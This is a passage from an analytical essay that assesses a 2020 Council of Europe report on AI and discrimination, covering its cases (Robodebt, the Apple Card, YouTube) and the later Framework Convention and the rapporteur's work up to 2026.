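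Robodebt is weaker evidence of discrimination. It harmed people with irregular work, which is not normally a protected ground. To show indirect discrimination, Lacroix would have needed figures such as how many of the false debts fell on women or disabled people, and he gives none. Several of his other public-sector cases also lack comparisons between groups. Sweden abandoned an automated system for jobseekers because 10 to 15% of its decisions were wrong, and the British authorities admitted errors in roughly 2% of monthly universal credit transactions. The automated adjustment of British school grades in 2020 is closer to evidence of discrimination, since it particularly affected pupils from disadvantaged areas.

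Robodebt did not use machine learning, and its central error came from a simple division. The Dutch state described SyRI as a simple decision tree, and the court found no sign of more advanced techniques. A law that covered only machine learning would therefore not have applied to Lacroix's best public-sector cases, which is a strong argument for regulating systems by what they do.

### The Apple Card

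Apple launched a credit card with the bank Goldman Sachs in August 2019. That November, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his credit limit was far higher than that of his wife, Jamie. Many others reported similar experiences. Lacroix states as fact that men received limits many times higher than women "in an identical situation", and he quotes Jamie Heinemeier Hansson at the start of two chapters.

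In March 2021, the New York State Department of Financial Services reported that it had examined the bank's data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state and found no unlawful discrimination against women. The bank assessed each applicant's own income and credit history, which can differ a lot between spouses even when they share their finances. Many couples had assumed that spouses with shared finances should get the same credit limit.

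The case is therefore no longer evidence of sex discrimination by an algorithm, at least in New York. Lacroix could not have known the result in September 2020, but he cites a news report about the investigation, so he knew it was under way and should have described the complaints as allegations.

The regulator did criticise the bank for poor customer service and a lack of transparency, so the case still supports his point about opacity. According to Lacroix, staff could only tell customers, "It's just the algorithm." If the bank had explained its decisions, many customers might never have suspected discrimination. The finding also doesn't undermine his argument about historical data, because a lender can treat men and women with the same credit history alike while those histories reflect past inequality.

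### YouTube

Lacroix writes that the algorithms of some websites, especially social media, have been shown to recommend "increasingly radicalised viewpoints". His main evidence is an experiment by Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google employee, who collected the videos that YouTube recommended during the 2016 American election. Many were extreme, and more favoured Trump than Clinton, whichever candidate's name the search began with. Lacroix also cites examples from a newspaper column, such as videos about jogging leading to videos about ultramarathons.

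Chaslot's method recorded what YouTube recommended but not what people watched, which later studies measured. *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi et al., 2021) tracked the browsing of more than 300,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019 and found little evidence that recommendations were drawing people into far-right content, which viewers often reached from elsewhere on the web. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen et al., 2023) combined a survey with the browsing data of 1,181 people. It found that a small group who already held resentful views about race or gender did most of the viewing of extremist channels, and that YouTube rarely recommended such channels to people who did not already follow them.

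A less reassuring study by Haroon and colleagues (2023) used 100,000 automated accounts and found that the share of problematic channels grew as an account followed more recommendations, especially for accounts on the far right. YouTube also changed its algorithm in 2019 to recommend less borderline content, so studies of later years cannot refute what Chaslot saw in 2016. But the general claim that the algorithm radicalises ordinary viewers now looks doubtful, and "it has been shown" was too strong even in 2020.

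The Assembly adopted a more careful version in Resolution 2343, which says only that the use of AI in information flows "has also been linked to the spread of online hate".

### "Narrow" AI

Lacroix writes in the appendix that all current AI is "narrow", meaning that each system performs a single, defined task. This view was common in 2020 but already slightly out of date. OpenAI had released GPT-3 that June, and it could translate, summarise and answer questions without separate training for each task. In 2026, companies and public authorities can use the same general-purpose model to sort job applications, write software and advise people on their benefits.

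Rules based on what a system does can still cover such models, because the law can apply to each use. Testing the models for discrimination is harder, because the developer cannot anticipate every use, and the employer or welfare office that knows the use often cannot inspect the model or its training data. Lacroix asks all of them to test, but he does not say how they should divide the work.

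## The report's effects and his later work, 2020 to 2026

Lacroix's report had little visible effect on the AI treaty that the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2024. It may have had somewhat more effect on a later recommendation on equality. After 2020 he worked mainly on LGBTI rights and on states that break their commitments to the Council of Europe, and AI became a smaller part of his work.

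### The governments' reply

In Recommendation 2183, the Assembly asked the Committee of Ministers to take equality into account in its work on AI. The Committee first sent the recommendation to three expert bodies. CAHAI, a temporary committee, was already studying whether a legal framework for AI was feasible. The other two were permanent steering committees, CDADI for anti-discrimination and CDDH for human rights in general.

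CDADI responded first, in January 2021. In its *Observations of the Steering Committee on Anti-Discrimination, Diversity and Inclusion* (2021), it welcomed the recommendation and promised to "continue to emphasise" equality in CAHAI's work. But it named a different text as the basis for work in this field, a 2018 Council of Europe study of AI and discrimination by Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, a Dutch law professor.

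The human rights committee was less enthusiastic. CDDH (2021) took note of the Assembly's resolution "with interest" and supported the work of CAHAI and CDADI. The committee thought a handbook on human rights and AI would be useful, but proposed postponing it to avoid duplicating what others were writing.

The Committee of Ministers adopted its reply on 22 September 2021, eleven months after the recommendation. It shared the Assembly's concerns, added that AI could also help to detect and reduce human bias, and promised to "bear in mind" the request in future work. The Assembly had asked for so little that agreeing placed no burden on the governments.

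The important news in the reply was what the ministers had decided four months earlier, at a meeting in Hamburg on 21 May 2021. They had given priority to CAHAI's work and told their deputies to focus on a possible binding instrument with general principles. Further instruments, binding or not, could then deal with particular sectors. The ministers wanted negotiations to start by May 2022.

### The Framework Convention

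Lacroix cannot have started this process, because the Committee of Ministers set up CAHAI on 11 September 2019, the day before he presented his introductory note to the Equality Committee. CAHAI agreed its feasibility study in December 2020, only two months after the Assembly adopted Resolution 2343. The study refers to equality many times, as the ministers pointed out in their reply. Lacroix may have influenced some of these references, but CDADI and the 2018 study are more likely sources.

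Other members of the Assembly also had a better claim to credit for the treaty than Lacroix, whose recommendation was more cautious. In 2021 the Committee of Ministers replied to at least three more Assembly recommendations on AI from the previous autumn, in *Need for democratic governance of artificial intelligence* (2021), *Justice by algorithm* (2021) and *Artificial intelligence and labour markets* (2021). In the first of these recommendations, which came from a report by Deborah Bergamini, an Italian member of the centre-right group, the Assembly explicitly asked governments to support a legally binding instrument. Stefan Schennach, an Austrian socialist, also wanted a European legal instrument. Aravot's *Anticipating the effects of AI on the world of work* (2020) reported his resolution on AI and work.

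CAHAI's successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence, negotiated the treaty with states from Europe and elsewhere, including the United States, Canada and Japan. The Committee of Ministers adopted it on 17 May 2024 as the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, with a full title that also names human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September. The Council of Europe describes it as the first legally binding international instrument on AI.

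Article 10 obliges states to make sure that activities throughout the life of an AI system respect equality, including gender equality, and the prohibition of discrimination under the law that already applies to them. States also undertake to adopt or maintain measures to overcome inequalities. Other articles cover remedies, risk management and oversight, so a fair comparison with the 2020 texts has to include those articles.

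| What the Assembly wanted in 2020 | What the Framework Convention requires |
|---|---|
| Laws against direct discrimination, indirect discrimination and discrimination by association | Respect for the prohibition of discrimination in existing law, with no new definition |
| No disproportionate burden of proof on victims | Enough information for people to contest a decision, but no rule on the burden of proof |
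| Full powers and enough resources for equality bodies | Independent oversight with the necessary powers and resources, by bodies that each state chooses |
| Notice to parliament and a public register | Neither |
| Testing before release and regularly afterwards | Testing before first use and after significant changes, "where appropriate", and monitoring of risks |

The article on equality is therefore broader than Lacroix's demands but much less specific. A state whose law does not cover discrimination by association does not have to add it. The rules on information come closer to what he wanted, since he had argued that victims could rarely prove their case against an opaque system.

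The treaty's obligations apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, but the rules for other companies are looser. Each state may either apply the same obligations to them or address the risks by other means consistent with the treaty's aims. Most of Lacroix's business examples, from advertising to recruitment, would fall under these looser rules.

The treaty also contains the kind of definition he had wanted to avoid. It covers systems that infer from their input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The official explanatory report contrasts these with simpler software that only follows rules written by people. Robodebt, one of his strongest examples, used simple division, so it would probably fall outside the treaty even if Australia joined.

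#### Ratification and Belgium

The convention enters into force about three months after it receives five ratifications, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe. When the Assembly debated AI and democracy on 24 June 2026, its members disagreed about how many ratifications the convention had. In the record of the sitting (PACE, 2026), the Ukrainian liberal Larysa Bilozir says that it has five and is in force. The Polish Christian democrat Danuta Jazłowiecka says that 20 countries and the EU had signed it, but only the EU had ratified it.

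Jazłowiecka is more likely to be right. Bilozir also put the number of signatories at 70 and dated the treaty's adoption to December 2024, seven months too late. The draft resolution that Karamanli published on 8 September in *The role of the OECD in evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) still invites states to ratify the convention "in order to allow its rapid entry into force", so it was probably not in force at that point.

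The EU signed the convention on behalf of its member states, including Belgium. The European Parliament gave its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Treaties the EU concludes bind its members under EU law, so the convention can cover Belgium without Belgium ratifying it separately.

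This arrangement makes entry into force harder. The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so its ratification does not count towards the three required from member states. If the EU's 27 members leave ratification to the EU, those three have to come from the Council of Europe's other 19 members.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is likely to matter more for Belgians, and it comes closer to one of Lacroix's demands. It requires public authorities to register their use of high-risk systems in an EU database, most of which is open to the public. Lacroix had asked for such a register four years earlier, but so had many other people, and the EU drafted the Act through its own institutions.

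### The recommendation on equality and AI

The Committee of Ministers has also adopted two recommendations, one on equality and AI and the other on technology-facilitated violence against women and girls, as CADE's *Council of Europe adopts recommendations on AI equality and technology-facilitated violence* reports. Neither is binding on states, but in the first the ministers call on governments to prevent and combat discrimination throughout the life of AI systems.

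In June 2021, the Council of Europe's Steering Committee for Human Rights wrote that the Steering Committee on Anti-Discrimination, Diversity and Inclusion (CDADI) had included an instrument on AI, non-discrimination and equality in its plans for 2022 and 2023. A committee of experts later drafted the text, which CDADI and the Gender Equality Commission were due to endorse at a joint meeting in November 2025. The Committee of Ministers was to adopt it after that, about two years later than the original plan implied.

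If Lacroix's report influenced any later Council of Europe text, it was most likely this one, since the subject is the same and the dates fit. In its January 2021 answer to his recommendation, CDADI promised only to "consider possible future work of its own", but by June it had a plan. Between those dates, however, the ministers had met in Hamburg and allowed for instruments for particular sectors, which explains the change at least as well as the report does.

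The two steering committees and the ministers all cited the Assembly's texts by number and did not name Lacroix. This is unsurprising, since a text belongs to the Assembly once it is adopted, but it makes his personal influence hard to trace. He probably added further official backing to a demand that specialists inside the Council of Europe were already making, and obliged the governments to answer it in writing.

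### LGBTI rights

From 25 January 2022 to 18 March 2024, Lacroix was the Equality Committee's general rapporteur on the rights of LGBTI people. A general rapporteur follows a subject beyond a single report and speaks out about events related to it.

He already had experience of the subject from his report on Armenia, Azerbaijan and Georgia, which the committee had assigned to him in September 2019. The report led to the Assembly's Resolution 2418 in January 2022. On 5 July 2021, while he was still preparing it, far-right groups in Tbilisi attacked more than 50 journalists, and the organisers of the city's Pride march called it off.

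Lacroix has kept speaking on the subject since his mandate ended. On 1 October 2026 he told the Assembly that Türkiye had arrested dozens of activists, community leaders and journalists since 12 September, in an operation called "My family is safe". PACE quotes him as calling the name "a cruel irony". Türkiye is a member of the Council of Europe, so the European Convention on Human Rights applies to these arrests.

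### Azerbaijan and the socialist group

Lacroix has sat on the Monitoring Committee since 24 June 2019, the day before he became rapporteur on AI. The committee checks whether states honour the commitments they made when they joined the Council of Europe.

National delegations submit their credentials to the Assembly every January, and the Assembly can refuse to ratify them. In January 2024 it refused to ratify Azerbaijan's, by 76 votes to 10. Azerbaijan had not invited the Assembly to observe its presidential election that February, and had repeatedly refused visits by the Assembly's rapporteurs. Azerbaijan's government responded by barring entry to the members who had voted against its delegation.

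In a speech on 24 June 2026, Lacroix said that Azerbaijan had declared him persona non grata along with many colleagues and had submitted no credentials in 2025 or 2026. He argued that the Assembly was still responsible for what happened there. He spoke about the country again later that afternoon, beginning with Hannah Arendt's description of dictatorship as a power that extends beyond politics.

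So far the sanction has not worked. Azerbaijan lost its seats and then chose to stay away, which leaves the Assembly with fewer ways to put pressure on it. But the country is still a member of the Council of Europe, and people there can still take cases to the European Court of Human Rights.

Lacroix was a vice-chair of the Socialists, Democrats and Greens group from 26 January to 29 June 2026, then became an ordinary member again. In his first week as vice-chair, he gave a speech on Gaza attacking members who in his view excused the deaths of 70,000 people, and another on Greenland warning that the balance of power could replace international rules in the Arctic. Since January 2026 he has also sat on a special committee on the New Democratic Pact, a Council of Europe initiative to strengthen democracy.

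### Back to AI

In autumn 2024, after the Belgian election, Lacroix gave up his full seat on the Equality Committee and returned to the Committee on Legal Affairs and Human Rights. Two days later, on 2 October, he rejoined its Sub-Committee on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, where he had served for a few weeks in 2019. He remains an alternate on the Equality Committee.

The sub-committee's agenda has moved away from discrimination, Lacroix's old subject. ALDE-PACE's *AI and democracy* lists the sub-committee's topics under its chair, the Swiss liberal Damien Cottier. They include ratification of the Framework Convention, armed conflict, elections, the role of the United Nations, the work of parliaments and the responsibilities of companies, but discrimination is not a separate item. In October 2025 the sub-committee and the Polish parliament held a conference in Warsaw on AI and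 lawmaking, with more than 100 participants, according to PACE's *Warsaw conference focuses on ensuring ethical AI* (2025).

AI does not seem to have been his priority in the Assembly. On 24 June 2026 he gave two speeches on Azerbaijan and one on food, but did not speak in that day's debate on AI and democracy, for which Bergamini was again the rapporteur. The debate ended with Resolution 2662, PACE's *Protecting democracy from disruptions caused by artificial intelligence* (2026). The Council of Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly warns of risks of AI* (2026) reports that members warned, among other things, that biased systems could discriminate against women or minorities.

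The Equality Committee has also returned to the subject, warning in a text on women and girls, which PACE has summarised, that AI can make discrimination "more systematic, faster, less visible and more difficult to challenge". Lacroix made a very similar argument in 2020.

#### The speech of 1 October 2026

Lacroix spoke about AI and jobs on 1 October 2026. He rejected both the story that robots will destroy millions of jobs and the story that AI will solve everything "as if by magic". He argued that the steam engine, electricity and computing had all transformed work without making it disappear.

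The occasion was almost certainly the debate on the report by Marietta Karamanli, a French member of Lacroix's group. The subject matches, and Cyprus News Agency's *Σε συζήτηση ΚΣΣΕ για αντίκτυπο ΤΝ στην εργασία* (2026) reported on that debate the same day. The Assembly sat in an enlarged form for this debate, with delegations from the European Parliament and from OECD countries outside the Council of Europe.

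The draft resolution that Karamanli's committee adopted on 8 September gives some support to both halves of his argument. It cites OECD figures showing that 27% of jobs are in the occupations at highest risk of automation, but also notes that employment has grown in the occupations most exposed to AI. The committee concluded that the number of jobs will depend on company decisions, retraining and negotiations with workers as well as on the technology, a point PACE highlighted in its summary.

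His appeal to history is less convincing. Steam engines and computers took over particular tasks, and people moved into work the machines could not do. If an AI system can also learn the new tasks, people may have fewer kinds of work to move into. The past shows that new technology does not have to end human work, but it is a poor guide to a technology that can do so many kinds of work.

The 2026 speech is consistent with the 2020 report, in which he largely left the subject of employment to Schennach. In the report he was concerned with people whom a system wrongly rejects, while in the speech he addressed what AI does to workers in general. In both he treated the outcome as something politics can change.

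Karamanli is more concrete on discrimination at work than Lacroix was in 2020. Her draft invites states to ensure that no automated system alone takes a seriously harmful decision on hiring, pay, promotion or dismissal. Anyone affected should get an understandable explanation, review by a qualified person and a legal remedy. Employers should assess the risks, including discrimination, together with workers before introducing a system. Lacroix and his colleagues had only invited developers to test their systems, without involving the people affected.

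The draft also deals with money, which the 2020 resolution barely addressed. It encourages collective bargaining over the gains from AI, shorter working hours where productivity allows, and voluntary schemes that give employees shares in their companies. These ideas fit Lacroix's socialism and his doubt that the benefits will spread by themselves.
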